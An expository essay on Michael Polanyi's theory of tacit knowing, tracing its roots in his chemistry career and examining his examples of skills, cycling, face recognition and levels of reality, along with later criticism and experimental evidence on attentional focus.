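# Michael Polanyi's theory of tacit knowledge in Personal Knowledge and The Tacit Dimension

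## How a physical chemist came to a theory of knowledge

Tacit knowing is Michael Polanyi's name for the act of relying on some things to attend to another. Cyclists stay upright through small movements they could not describe, and people recognise a friend at a glance but cannot say which features they went by. Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian physical chemist who became a philosopher, set out the idea in two books, *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He concluded that all knowledge, including the exact sciences, depends on things the knower relies on without attending to them. In the introduction to the second book, he summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", a line the historian of physics Gerald Holton quotes in *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science* (1992).

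### The ideal of impersonal knowledge

Polanyi was attacking the common view that scientific knowledge consists of explicit statements, in words or formulas, which scientists accept or reject by rules that give the same result whoever applies them. On this view, hunches, skills and convictions may help a scientist come up with an idea, but they are not part of what the scientist then knows.

Holton traces the picture to the logical positivists, philosophers active between the wars. In their most extreme writings they seemed to hold that science rests on sense data alone and that questions no laboratory can test are meaningless. Their ally Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" and gave philosophers only the second, the logical analysis of a finished theory. A positivist can then accept any story about an inspired or dexterous scientist and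 answer that it belongs to discovery. Polanyi therefore needed to find the personal element in how scientists judge theories as well as in how they invent them.

For his positive account, Polanyi turned to psychology. The Gestalt psychologists had found that people perceive wholes, and that a part seems different when isolated from its whole. A note in a tune, for example, has a character that it lacks when played alone. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) described seeing in the same way: a viewer attends only to the object while relying on clues from all over the field of vision and from the muscles that move the eyes and hold up the body. He acknowledged drawing on Gestalt psychology "throughout" that paper. But according to Holton, he departed from it by refusing to reduce a Gestalt to the way impressions settle on the retina or in the brain, and called it the result of an "active shaping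 of experience". Perception is then something a person does, well or badly, and so a possible model for knowledge in general.

### Berlin

Polanyi trained as a doctor in Budapest and taught himself most of his science. In *Michael Polanyi, The Scientist*, his son John Polanyi counts fifteen papers from 1910 to 1917, fourteen of them under his father's name alone. In 1913 Polanyi argued that entropy, the thermodynamic measure of disorder, should fall to zero under infinite pressure, as it does at absolute zero. Einstein liked the paper and wrote to him about it, but nobody can produce infinite pressure, and nothing came of the idea.

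Polanyi joined the new Institute of Fibre Chemistry in Berlin in the autumn of 1920. In *My Time with X-rays and Crystals* (1962), he recalled his first visit to Fritz Haber, a chemist who directed a nearby institute. Haber had read his speculative papers on the speed of chemical reactions, and told him that reaction velocity was "a world problem" and that he should "cook a piece of meat". Polanyi took this to mean that he must first prove himself as a craftsman and that the rest would follow. Looking back, he thought Haber had perhaps been right. But he added that discovery also needs the gift of recognising a problem that is ripe, that will stretch one's powers fully without exceeding them, and that is worth the effort, though he gave no rule for telling when a problem is ripe.

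Polanyi's task was to explain an X-ray pattern from cellulose. His director, Reginald Herzog, had just sent an X-ray beam through a bundle of ramie fibres and obtained dots in symmetrical sets of four. Polanyi knew almost nothing about X-ray diffraction, but within days he had learnt the theory and concluded that the fibre contains many small crystals, all parallel to its length but turned at random around it. He then noticed that the dots lay on a series of hyperbolae, and worked out a formula relating these curves to the distance at which the structure repeats along the fibre. From this he obtained the elementary cell, the smallest repeating unit of the crystal, and found that it had room for only four sugar units. This fitted two possible structures for cellulose, either one giant chain of linked sugars or a heap of very small molecules.

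When Polanyi reported this to Haber's colloquium, the chemists protested. Most did not believe in giant molecules, and the alternative looked absurdly small. Polanyi later admitted that he enjoyed the quarrel when he should have been establishing the chain structure. Accounts differ on what he gave up. The historian of chemistry Mary Jo Nye writes in *Michael Polanyi (1891-1976)* that he proposed a long-chain structure in 1921 and, though it was correct, dropped it after strong opposition. In his own telling, he never chose between the two structures. He lacked the "chemical sense" to eliminate the smaller one and failed to see why the question mattered.

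Two dots on the cellulose diagram lay slightly away from the positions that Polanyi's analysis predicted. The discrepancy weakened his confidence, and he partly blamed it for his weak follow-up, but he did not reject the analysis. He was glad to have disobeyed the "Sunday school precepts" that require scientists to abandon a theory over a single contrary fact. Forty years later he still did not know why the dots were out of place.

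The episode damages only a crude version of the ideal of impersonal rules, since any sensible rule allows for small errors of measurement. Still, Polanyi knew of no source of error that would explain the two stray dots, and he had to decide whether they refuted the theory or could be left unexplained. That decision was part of testing a theory, so Reichenbach's division gives no reason to set it aside. Polanyi later generalized the point against the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists seek to refute their own conjectures. In a reply that Holton quotes, Polanyi wrote that the effort of discovery "risks defeat, but never seeks it".

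Manual skill became important in Polanyi's work on metal crystals. He wanted to know why solids are so much weaker than calculation suggests (rock salt should have been thousands of times stronger than it was), and his group needed single crystals in the form of wires to find out. The existing method was to draw a thread out of molten metal at the speed at which it solidified, but the metal kept coming out in lumps. His colleague Hermann Mark, whom Polanyi credited with "manipulative skill bordering on genius", laid a sheet of mica with a hole in it over the liquid, and a smooth cylinder came through. Polanyi thought that without this trick the group's work on how metals deform might never have happened. The trick can be described in one sentence, so it is hardly an example of knowledge that nobody can put into words, but Mark could not have passed on the knack of thinking of it so easily.

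By April 1932, Polanyi's work on solids had led him to a theory that crystals deform easily because of an irregularity in their structure, now called a dislocation. Egon Orowan in Berlin and G. I. Taylor in England reached similar ideas independently. Polanyi concluded that scientists reveal hidden knowledge once the state of a field has made it accessible. He could therefore insist on the scientist's personal part in knowing without regarding the results as inventions. He also admitted that his own convictions had led him to miss a clue. An experiment of 1924 had shown that bending a crystal one way weakens it for bending back, but he overlooked this because he was so taken with the opposite effect, the hardening of crystals under deformation.

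### The adsorption theory

Polanyi's longest dispute was over adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to the surface of a solid. He first published on it in 1914 and made the full theory his doctoral thesis in 1917. He supposed that the solid attracts molecules at some distance, so gas can build up in several layers. The American chemist Irving Langmuir had a rival theory in which the gas forms a single layer, held by the short-range electrical forces that physicists were then using to explain the chemical bond. Army service, illness and the upheavals in Hungary had kept Polanyi from learning about these forces, according to Kmeczkó (2022) in *A személyes életív tapasztalatai mint tudománytörténeti példák Polányi Mihály filozófiájában*, a Hungarian study of how Polanyi turned his own life into philosophical examples.

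Polanyi presented his theory of adsorption in Berlin in 1921. Critics, including Einstein, objected that attraction over such distances was impossible, and Polanyi felt afterwards that he had barely kept his reputation as a scientist. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London helped him show that quantum mechanics does supply such a force, but very little changed. Langmuir received the Nobel Prize in 1932. Polanyi had by then believed in his own theory for more than fifteen years, but he could not teach it when he later held a chair in Manchester. The theory was only slowly gaining acceptance when he told the story in "The Potential Theory of Adsorption" (1963). He thought physicists and chemists had neglected it because they were absorbed in the novelties of electron theory, and because evidence alone does not decide what a scientific community finds worth its attention.

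Kmeczkó adds two points that complicate the moral. Polanyi confessed that he would never have begun the work if he had known about the mistaken objections it would meet, so he benefited from not knowing. He also continued to defend scientific orthodoxy, because without it nobody could tell a serious contribution from nonsense. But the case can also support the opposite conclusion. If chemists kept rejecting a theory after London had removed the main objection to it, an admirer of impersonal rules may say that they needed more impartial testing and less regard for fashion. Polanyi showed that personal judgement operates in science, but he still needed to argue that science could not do with less of it.

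### From the laboratory to the two books

Politics drew Polanyi away from chemistry. In 1933 the Nazi regime barred people it defined as Jews from civil-service posts, and he left for the University of Manchester, whose offer he had turned down the year before. He was also watching the Soviet Union closely. Nye records in *Scientific Practice and Politics* that he had been there four times by 1935. That year in Moscow he discussed the planning of research with Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Communist theorist. According to the introduction to *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi was struck that a doctrine whose persuasive power came from its claim to scientific certainty left no room for independent scientific thought.

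In Britain, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and other left-wing scientists wanted science to be centrally planned, as did the physicist Patrick Blackett, Polanyi's good friend in Manchester. Polanyi founded a society to defend scientists' freedom to choose their own problems. Genetics then came under attack in the Soviet Union, where Trofim Lysenko promoted plant-breeding theories at odds with Mendelian heredity. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov could not convince his accusers that Western genetics was true. According to Nye, Polanyi said this failure led him to write about science instead of continuing to do it.

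If a geneticist cannot defeat Lysenko by pointing to the facts, scientists need other grounds for dismissing him. Polanyi's philosophy finds those grounds in training. He held that science passes from master to apprentice, much of it by demonstration and imitation, and that only people who have completed such an apprenticeship may speak for it. Nye infers that Polanyi would have excluded Lysenko for this reason. But a profession can also use this criterion against an outsider who is right, and Polanyi had been such an outsider in 1921.

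*Science, Faith and Society* (1946) was Polanyi's first book of philosophical essays. Two years later, Manchester let him exchange his chair of chemistry for one in social studies. He gave the Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1951 and 1952, and developed them into *Personal Knowledge* over the following years with help from the philosopher Marjorie Grene. *The Tacit Dimension*, a shorter book, grew out of his 1962 Terry Lectures at Yale.

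*Personal Knowledge* has 428 pages and *The Tacit Dimension* 108, according to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*. *Personal Knowledge* begins with Copernicus and the meaning of objectivity, takes up skills and language, and devotes a whole part to justification, with chapters on doubt and commitment. Polanyi's purpose was to be able to "hold firmly to what I believe to be true" while knowing that it might be false (quoted in Friedrich's 2012 review of Nye's *Michael Polanyi and His Generation*). Personal knowledge, in his sense, depends on the knower's skill and commitment, yet the knower claims that it is true for everyone. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that people know more than they can tell, and goes on to the emergence of higher levels of organisation in nature and to science as a society of explorers. Friedrich calls it an abridged and more accessible variant.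 It is more accessible, but it replaces the defence of commitment central to the longer book with an analysis of how tacit knowing works.

### Did the chemistry produce the philosophy?

Polanyi's Berlin stories cannot prove that his theory came from the events they describe. He published the essays on X-rays and adsorption in 1962 and 1963, four and five years after *Personal Knowledge*, and he wrote the first from memory, without even his own papers to hand. Friedrich notes that none of the many historical examples in *Personal Knowledge* comes from Polanyi's own research. By the time he told these stories, he had a finished philosophy for them to illustrate, and he chose and shaped them accordingly. He may well have learnt from the events when they happened.

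Some earlier evidence suggests that the idea had origins outside the laboratory. In a 1917 Hungarian article on the conditions for a lasting peace, which Kmeczkó quotes, Polanyi wrote that prejudices are rooted in tacit assumptions that direct people's thinking without their knowledge. He was writing about politics, and had not yet met Haber or seen an X-ray diagram. Alessio Tartaro, writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery*, also finds seeds of tacit knowledge in the early writings. But in February 1919 Polanyi published a short piece calling for an exact sociology, as precise as mathematics, to replace democratic politics, which is close to the outlook he later spent decades attacking.

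Nye's historical account gives politics the largest role. She argues that Polanyi's truly original ideas about science appeared in openly political writings well before *Personal Knowledge*. She also gives his chemistry an important role, mainly through the scientific community around it. He idealised the memory of his circle of colleagues in Berlin and modelled his picture of scientific life on it. According to Schmitt's summary of her argument in *The Personal and the Paradigmatic*, the reception of Polanyi's work on adsorption and X-rays also helped to form his views on authority. Schmitt himself would emphasise the individual scientist making choices, and thinks Polanyi contributed more to the psychology of discovery than to the sociology of science.

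John Polanyi, a chemist and Nobel laureate, gives the strongest reason to doubt that his father's philosophy simply recorded what research had felt like from the inside. Michael Polanyi disliked statistical explanations of chemical reactions and wanted to follow each collision as a clear chain of cause and effect. *Personal Knowledge* insists that the viewer must project himself onto what he views, yet in his science, his son writes, "he strove nonetheless for the ideal of untainted vision, as we all do". If so, Michael Polanyi did not consciously practise his later philosophy when he did research. This doesn't refute the philosophy, because a scientist may aim at a view free of personal distortion and still rely on skills and judgements that no rule contains. Polanyi himself held that the ideal of detachment does no harm in science only because scientists disregard it in practice.

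In the same years, Polanyi defended a theory that radiation sets off chemical reactions. Einstein disliked that theory too, as did Max Born and James Franck, and this time the critics were right. Neither of the two essays is about it, and a reader who knew only the adsorption story would think too highly of stubbornness. Holton complains that Polanyi never quite admitted how often a scientist's intimations of hidden truth are wrong.

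Polanyi's work in chemistry mostly informed the parts of his philosophy about scientific life: how scientists choose problems, how they handle stray results and how much power received opinion has. He acknowledged that his account of how the mind joins parts into a whole came from Gestalt psychology. In *Tacit Knowing*, published in the same year as the X-ray essay, he explained it using examples of cyclists, swimmers, skiers, doctors at the bedside and a blind man feeling his way with a stick.

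## Skills and the two kinds of awareness

The chapter "Skills" in *Personal Knowledge* starts from the claim that a skilled performer succeeds by observing "a set of rules which are not known as such" to the performer (quoted in Tsoukas, 2002, *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*). Swimming is one of Polanyi's examples. Swimmers stay afloat partly by regulating their breath, since a body floats higher with more air in the lungs, but few of them could explain this. Polanyi thought they hit on the method by unconscious trial and error, and may go on improving without ever identifying the causes of their success.

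Such a swimmer does more than conform to a rule, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, because swimming can be done incorrectly. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* quotes a passage in which Polanyi separates actions from laws of nature on the ground that an action "can succeed or fail". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi added that it makes no sense to credit people with knowing how to swim and deny that they know how to coordinate the muscular acts involved, so they must know those acts even though they cannot tell what they are. A sceptic may still refuse to call this knowledge, but that is largely a disagreement about the word. Polanyi wanted to explain how swimmers get something right that they cannot describe.

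### The hammer and the nail

Polanyi explains skills by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A carpenter hammering in a nail watches the nail and adjusts each stroke to its effect. Polanyi calls the carpenter's awareness of the nail focal awareness, meaning awareness of what a person is attending to. The carpenter also feels the handle against their palm and needs that feeling to guide the hammer, but does not attend to it. Polanyi calls this subsidiary awareness, meaning awareness of something a person relies on while attending to something else. The same feeling becomes focal if the carpenter attends to it, for example when checking for a blister.

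Polanyi calls the things a person relies on in this way particulars. Together they make up a comprehensive entity, here the skilled stroke, and he calls the mental act that joins them integration. In *Tacit Knowing* he extended the term "tacit knowing" to cover integration as well as the particulars.

Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, yet could not state the principles that keep a skier upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi cited a 1959 experiment in which people learnt to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters had to amplify its electrical signal a million times to observe it. The skier's awareness and the twitch are both subsidiary because the person relies on them to achieve something else.

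### Balancing a bicycle

Polanyi's best-known example comes with some physics. Suppose a bicycle starts to fall to the left. The rider steers left, so that the bicycle travels in a curve, and in the curve the rider feels a push outward, to the right, which works against the fall. This push increases with the square of the speed and weakens as the curve gets wider. Gravity tips the bicycle over more strongly the further it leans. The two effects cancel when

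r = v² / (g tan α)

where r is the radius of the turn, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and α the angle of lean. For small angles, tan α is nearly proportional to α itself, which gives the version that Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, printed: the radius varies as the square of the speed over the angle of imbalance.

At 5 metres per second, an easy pace in town, a cyclist leaning 5° needs to turn with a radius of about 29 metres. At 10 metres per second, the same lean needs a radius of about 117 metres, four times as large. At 5 metres per second with a 10° lean, the radius is about 14 metres.

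Nobody learns to ride from these figures. A turn of exactly the right radius only stops the bicycle from falling further, and the rider has to turn more sharply to come upright. Riders also control the radius only indirectly, by moving the handlebars. On a bicycle with its axles a metre apart, the 29-metre turn means moving the front wheel by about two degrees and the 117-metre turn by about half a degree. A learner applying the formula would have to measure the lean and the speed, work out the radius, convert it into a handlebar angle and make the movement before the lean changed. Polanyi concluded that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". Tsoukas adds that riders respond to many other particulars that the formula omits, and that a list of elements does not show anyone how to combine them. Medical students can memorise every bone, artery and nerve without knowing how they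 fit together inside the body.

The sociologist Harry Collins draws a different conclusion from the bicycle example. In an exchange about his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), he argued that how people experience knowledge depends on the bodies they happen to have. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. A bicycle there would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple, giving its rider more time to think. That is still rather little time for calculation, but in much weaker gravity, or with a much faster brain, a rider could balance by consulting the formula. On this account, people on Earth can't do so because their brains and bodies are too slow, not because of anything in the knowledge itself.

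Collins also thinks that people can make a skill explicit by building a machine that performs it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly in 1968 that if a machine reproduces what an organism does, an English translation of the machine's program expresses what the organism tacitly knows. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge* objects that similar results can have different causes, so a person who takes apart a quartz watch learns little about a clockwork one. Likewise, a robot that stayed upright by calculating v²/(g tan α) would show that the formula is enough for balance, but not that cyclists use it.

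The philosopher Charles Lowney replied to Collins on Polanyi's behalf in the Polanyi Society exchange. Lowney sees no contradiction in calling a skill tacit and then printing its formula, because Polanyi accepted that people can put much of their tacit knowledge into words. On Lowney's reading, "tacit" describes how knowledge functions. Something a cyclist learns from a physics book becomes tacit once the cyclist relies on it without attending to it. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book in the same issue, thinks Polanyi and Collins were asking different questions. Polanyi wanted to understand how people solve problems and make discoveries, whereas Collins wants to separate knowledge that people could in principle make explicit from knowledge they could not.

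Lowney also doubts that bodily skills are as mechanical as Collins claims. A martial artist may respond to an unfamiliar strike with a new move that turns out to be right. Collins answered that society decides what counts as right, since hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would also win the fight. His answer explains why some winning moves are not allowed, but it hardly explains how the fighter found a good one.

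Collins seems to be correct about balance, and Polanyi had already conceded most of the point. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that it may be possible to find out how cyclists stay upright, and insisted only that they can ride without having found out. LSE distinguishes a weak reading of his word "unspecifiable", that people can use a rule nobody has stated for them, from a strong reading, that nobody could ever state the rule. The bicycle supports only the weak reading, and LSE suggests that Polanyi used the strong one to impress readers while keeping the weak one to fall back on. Even on the weak reading, however, he can still say that a complete physics of cycling would not make anyone a cyclist.

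### Maxims, masters and pupils

Advice helps learners, but only if they already have some of the skill it describes. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi calls the rules of an art maxims because they depend on this prior skill. "Keep your eye on the ball" is useful to a batsman with a reasonable swing but is little help to a complete beginner. Polanyi also imagines someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. This person must use the illustrations to identify the pedals and levers, then sit at the wheel and try out the operations. By the time the learner can drive, the text has moved to the back of the mind and a skill has almost entirely replaced it.

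Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* that instructors can teach a skill without being able to tell it, in reply to the objection that teaching a skill shows it can be told. Lessons succeed only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and to that extent the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do. He compared this to teaching a word by pointing at several examples, where the pupil has to work out what they have in common. Pupils who manage it have discovered something that the teacher could not tell them and that, as Polanyi added in 1966, they cannot tell themselves.

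This answer may apply too widely. Any instruction, including one for long division, needs a pupil who understands it, so by Polanyi's standard nobody can fully tell anyone anything. He would have accepted that, since he believed that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing. But the answer then removes the contrast between long division and cycling that made the skill examples striking.

It is also unclear how much of what pupils discover for themselves could not have been told to them. In 1974 Collins published a study of scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, which they managed only through contact with people who had already built one. He later judged, in the Polanyi Society exchange, that much of what they picked up was knowledge anyone could have put into words. Sometimes people were keeping secrets, and sometimes they did not realize that the other person needed to know. Henry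 found something similar in medicine. He and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them using the recordings. Most of the comments concerned things the speakers had simply failed to notice at the time. If Collins and Henry are right, a master's silence is poor evidence that the master's knowledge is unspecifiable unless someone has asked the right questions.

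Polanyi himself was much less optimistic about the value of questions in apprenticeship. In the passages of *Personal Knowledge* that LSE quotes, he says that apprentices who imitate a master pick up even those rules "which are not explicitly known to the master himself", but only if they surrender to the example uncritically. He concluded that an art is "altogether lost" if it goes unused for a generation, and that a society which wants to keep such knowledge must submit to tradition. This fits his argument against Lysenko about the training of scientists, but it fits less well with his account of swimmers, who invent a method by trial and error. If people can discover an art without a master, they can presumably rediscover a lost one, though it might take a long time. Polanyi also doesn't discuss in these passages that apprentices who imitate uncritically will copy the master's bad habits,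 because they cannot tell which habits matter.

Connoisseurship, the counterpart of practical skill, is expertise in judging things, as when a wine taster grades a vintage or a doctor recognises a disease at the bedside. Polanyi pointed out that doing and judging often go together, as when a doctor taps a patient's body and interprets the sound and feel. Textbooks list the symptoms, but students cannot use the lists until they have practised on patients under a teacher. Some 800,000 insect species were known when Polanyi was writing, and insect experts need many years of professional practice before they can classify new specimens reliably.

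Polanyi was of two minds about whether instruments could replace connoisseurs. In *Personal Knowledge*, according to LSE, he wrote that connoisseurship survives in science and technology only where nobody has replaced it with "a measurable grading". Yet Gulick quotes him elsewhere calling it a feat that nobody can "ever" fully specify in explicit rules. The two remarks are compatible if an instrument can match an expert's verdicts without reaching them the same way. The first remark is more useful in practice, because LSE is right that connoisseurship easily shades into delusion and fraud. A doctor's diagnosis can be checked against the later course of the disease, but it is harder to know what would count as a mistake by a wine taster.

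### The pianist's fingers

According to Polanyi, people cannot perform a skill while attending to its parts. Pianists who shift their attention from the music to their fingers get confused and may have to stop. In *Personal Knowledge* he concluded that focal and subsidiary awareness are mutually exclusive. Preston (2022), in *Gestalt Epistemology*, traces the idea to the Gestalt psychologists' work on tunes and other wholes. Preston accepts much of what Polanyi built on it but thinks Polanyi took it too far in his conclusions about the "destruction" of meaning. The idea does not automatically extend from tunes to skills. A listener may lose the melody by concentrating on one note, but it does not follow that a pianist will falter by concentrating on their fingers.

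Polanyi's explanation of the paralysis changed over time. In 1958 he attributed it to the "logical unspecifiability" of the particulars. In *Tacit Knowing* he explained that people who attend exclusively to a thing in itself cannot at the same time rely on it to attend to something else. This is true, but only because of the word "exclusively". It leaves open what happens when a pianist gives the fingers a little attention, or checks them for a moment between phrases. By 1966 Polanyi was dissatisfied with his first account because it did not show how a shift of attention causes the paralysis. His new explanation relied on the direction of attention. Pianists normally attend from their fingers to the music, and looking at the fingers draws attention away from the music. He also admitted that the loss of meaning is "hardly ever complete", which turned an all-or-nothing principle into a claim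 about degrees that psychologists can test.

The psychologist Gabriele Wulf and colleagues ran the first relevant experiments in 1998. They told some learners on a ski simulator to concentrate on their feet and others to concentrate on its wheels. In a second experiment, learners on a balance platform concentrated either on their feet or on markers on the platform. In both experiments, those who concentrated on the apparatus learnt better. Researchers call attention to the body an internal focus and attention to the effect of the movement an external focus. Polanyi's theory predicts that an external focus works better, at least for people who have already acquired the skill.

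Dozens of further studies seemed to agree. Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, including Wulf, pooled them in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021). They measured the advantage of external focus in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two conditions in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For immediate performance, where the same people tried both kinds of focus, the advantage was 0.26 across 73 studies with 1,824 participants. For learning, where experimenters compared separate groups and tested them again later, it was 0.58 across 40 studies with 1,274 participants, both when people repeated the task they had practised and when they tried a variation on it. The advantage did not depend on how skilled the participants were.

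These averages are reliable only if researchers published their failures as readily as their successes. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external focus*, fitted 36 statistical models to the same data. Many of these models allowed for selective publication. A journal may prefer significant results, for instance, or accept near misses more readily than clear failures. The models that best explained the data counted for more in the final estimate. After this correction, the advantage in performance fell from 0.26 to 0.01. The advantage on the repeated task fell from 0.58 to 0.15, and the advantage on the variation fell to 0.09.

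Chua and colleagues had concluded that no amount of publication bias could reduce the advantage to zero. McKay and colleagues reply that this holds only for the one kind of bias Chua's team had modelled, in which journals reject all disappointing results at the same rate. The reply is convincing, especially because researchers in this field had not registered their plans in advance and so could have emphasised whichever measurement came out best. For performance, the data were nearly six times as likely if there is no average effect as if there is one. For the repeated task the ratio was only 1.3, so a small benefit to learning remains quite possible. The results also varied a good deal between studies, for reasons nobody has yet identified.

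These results count against Polanyi's general claim. If attending to one's movements reliably disrupted a skill, an external focus would have a clear average advantage, but after the correction it has almost none. An internal focus may still harm performance in some conditions, and playing a sonata from memory is very different from standing on a balance platform. The experiments also cannot test the extreme case in which someone attends only to the parts, since people told to think about their feet do not forget what they are trying to do.

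Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes the claim. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often do attend to their movements while performing at their best, and that monitoring and deliberate control can be part of what makes them good. Polanyi's example of the skier suggests a possible reply. The skier is intensely aware of every part of the body but relies on that awareness to get down the slope, and Montero's dancers might likewise be conscious of their limbs in a subsidiary way. But Polanyi's defenders could say the same about any performer whose attention to the body did no harm, and then nothing would count against the theory. To test this reply, psychologists would need to distinguish focal from subsidiary awareness without relying on how well the performance went.

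## Recognising a face and the from-to structure of knowing

People can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi often returned to this example because it extends the lesson of cycling and swimming to knowledge that involves no obvious bodily performance. He pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that almost any description of a friend would fit millions of other people.

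The British police had a method that relied less on words. They kept a slide file of 550 facial features, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness picked the ones most like the criminal's, and the police assembled them into a picture. The file offered ample variety, since 550 features divided equally among five parts of the face would make about 16 billion faces. Polanyi noted that the result could still serve only as one clue among others. *Varieties of biometric facial techniques for detecting offenders* (Frowd, 2010) reports that when psychologists later tested the feature-by-feature method under lifelike conditions, it rarely produced a recognisable image. Witnesses choose from pictures, so a poor vocabulary cannot fully explain this. An article in *The Psychologist* (2008) explains that people are bad at selecting single features as well as at describing them. They process a face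 as a whole, and each feature looks different when the features around it change.

Polanyi's other case was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. When investigators showed Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking. This case is weaker evidence than the police file, because a spy may have other reasons for being slow to identify an accomplice, and the film gave Fuchs new information, such as Gold's gait.

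### From the features to the face

Polanyi borrowed the words "proximal" and "distal" from anatomy to describe such cases. The proximal term is what a person relies on, here the features, and the distal term is what the person attends to, here the face. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (1964), a lecture at Duke University, he said that people attend *from* the first *to* the second. *The Tacit Dimension* divides this from-to structure into four aspects.

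Polanyi used the functional aspect, the relation just described, to explain why people may be unable to specify the features. People cannot feel some clues, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help determine how far away an object looks. Polanyi called other clues marginal, because a viewer sees them from the corner of the eye and could look straight at them.

The phenomenal aspect concerns how things look. A viewer notices the features in the appearance of the face, so drooping eyelids may register only as tiredness. Polanyi suggested a simple way to see how much unattended clues contribute. If a person looks at their own finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. Without the paper, the finger seems to stay the same size because the viewer also relies on the surroundings that the paper hides.

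The semantic aspect is that the face is what the features mean. Polanyi admitted that this may sound far-fetched, because the meaning is in the same place as the features. The two are easier to separate when a blind man taps the ground with a stick. The stick jerks against his palm, but he feels what the jerks mean at its far end.

From these three aspects, Polanyi deduced an ontological one, which is that people who grasp a whole take it to be real. Someone who meets an acquaintance identifies a person, not merely an appearance. By "real" Polanyi meant that the whole can go on revealing itself in ways nobody can foresee, as an acquaintance can.

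A convincing whole may be an illusion. The psychologist Adelbert Ames built a crooked room that looks rectangular from one viewing point, so that a small boy in one corner seems taller than a grown man in the other. In 1866 Hermann von Helmholtz had explained such illusions as unconscious reasoning, which here would start from the premise that rooms are rectangular. Polanyi replied that viewers could equally well start from the premise that boys are smaller than men, and conclude that the room is crooked. He thought they see a normal room because of the combined weight of the thousands of normal rooms they have seen before. They still see it after they learn about the trick. A follower of Helmholtz could answer that past experience may also determine how much weight each premise gets in unconscious reasoning, which would make the two accounts quite similar. Polanyi classed the illusion as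 mistaken tacit knowing. If so, the coherent look of a whole is evidence, but not proof, that the whole is real.

### Levels of reality

Polanyi extended the ontological aspect to the structure of things themselves. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that Turkis (2025) quotes, he called it plausible that the structure of comprehension matches the structure of the thing comprehended. If people know a whole by attending from its parts to the whole, then real wholes should also have two levels, with separate principles for the parts and for the whole.

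Polanyi illustrated this with his wristwatch in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*. Physics and chemistry apply to its springs and wheels just as they would to a heap of scrap, so they don't determine how the parts are shaped and connected. The principles of watchmaking determine that. He then extended the idea to things with more levels. A speech has five: voice, words, sentences, style and composition. Each level leaves the one above it partly undetermined, so nobody can derive a vocabulary from phonetics or a grammar from a vocabulary. In living things the levels run from chemistry through muscular action and inborn behaviour to intelligence and, at the top, responsible choice.

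Turkis finds Polanyi's metaphysics at its clearest and most systematic here, but still calls the result "patchy". Turkis also concludes that everything real has the structure of a comprehensive entity, which Polanyi never stated outright. Gulick (2026), in *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo-Polanyianism*, rejects deducing what exists from how people know. He thinks people learn that the world is independent of them chiefly through bodily resistance, as when someone kicks a large stone and hurts a foot.

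Gulick also attacks the examples. He says that speakers begin with an aim, rather than starting with a voice and adding words to it. He objects to another of Polanyi's hierarchies, that of brickmaker, architect and town planner, on the grounds that making bricks does not cause anyone to design buildings. Polanyi could have agreed, since his point was that the lower level does not account for the higher one. Gulick's stronger objection is that the choice of levels reflects the analyst's interests. One could equally divide a speech by the origin of its ideas or the speaker's political ambitions.

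The psychologist John Beloff had already told Polanyi, in a passage that Jha quotes, that a theory of knowledge implies nothing about what exists, except about the knower. Phil Mullins, in *Comprehension and the “Comprehensive Entity”*, reads Polanyi's remarks about real wholes more modestly, as restating his claim that knowers actively shape their knowledge. This reading weakens Beloff's objection but gives up much of the metaphysics. The watch argument may not need the theory of tacit knowing, since someone who thought that people recognise watches by a checklist could still accept that physics does not explain what a watch is for.

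Polanyi's vocabulary was changing in these years. Mullins shows that Polanyi rarely used the phrase "comprehensive entity" in *Personal Knowledge*, where it came up in discussing living things, and later applied it to any object of knowledge. "Tacit knowing" is a safer guide to what he meant than "tacit knowledge", because the meaning of the latter varies. In *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną (tacit knowledge) w poglądach Michaela Polanyiego*, a Polish study of the term, Zmyślony (2012) found it only twice in *Personal Knowledge*. The first use refers to a person's unspoken grasp of what a text says, and the second to scientists' sense of what science really is, which lets them work well even when the official statement of their method is bad. In *The Tacit Dimension* the term mostly concerns problem-solving, and includes a scientist's hunch about what a discovery will lead to.

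### Shocks, twitches and spectacles

Polanyi believed that psychologists had isolated the from-to relation in the laboratory. Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary taught people to expect an electric shock after five of ten nonsense syllables, then flashed the syllables very briefly. People often named the wrong syllable, but their bodies still reacted more often to the shock syllables than to the others, as Adams (1957) notes in *Laboratory Studies of Behavior without Awareness*. Lazarus and McCleary called this subception, meaning that people respond to a signal they cannot identify. Polanyi's explanation was that people directed their attention to the shock and knew the syllables only as a warning of it.

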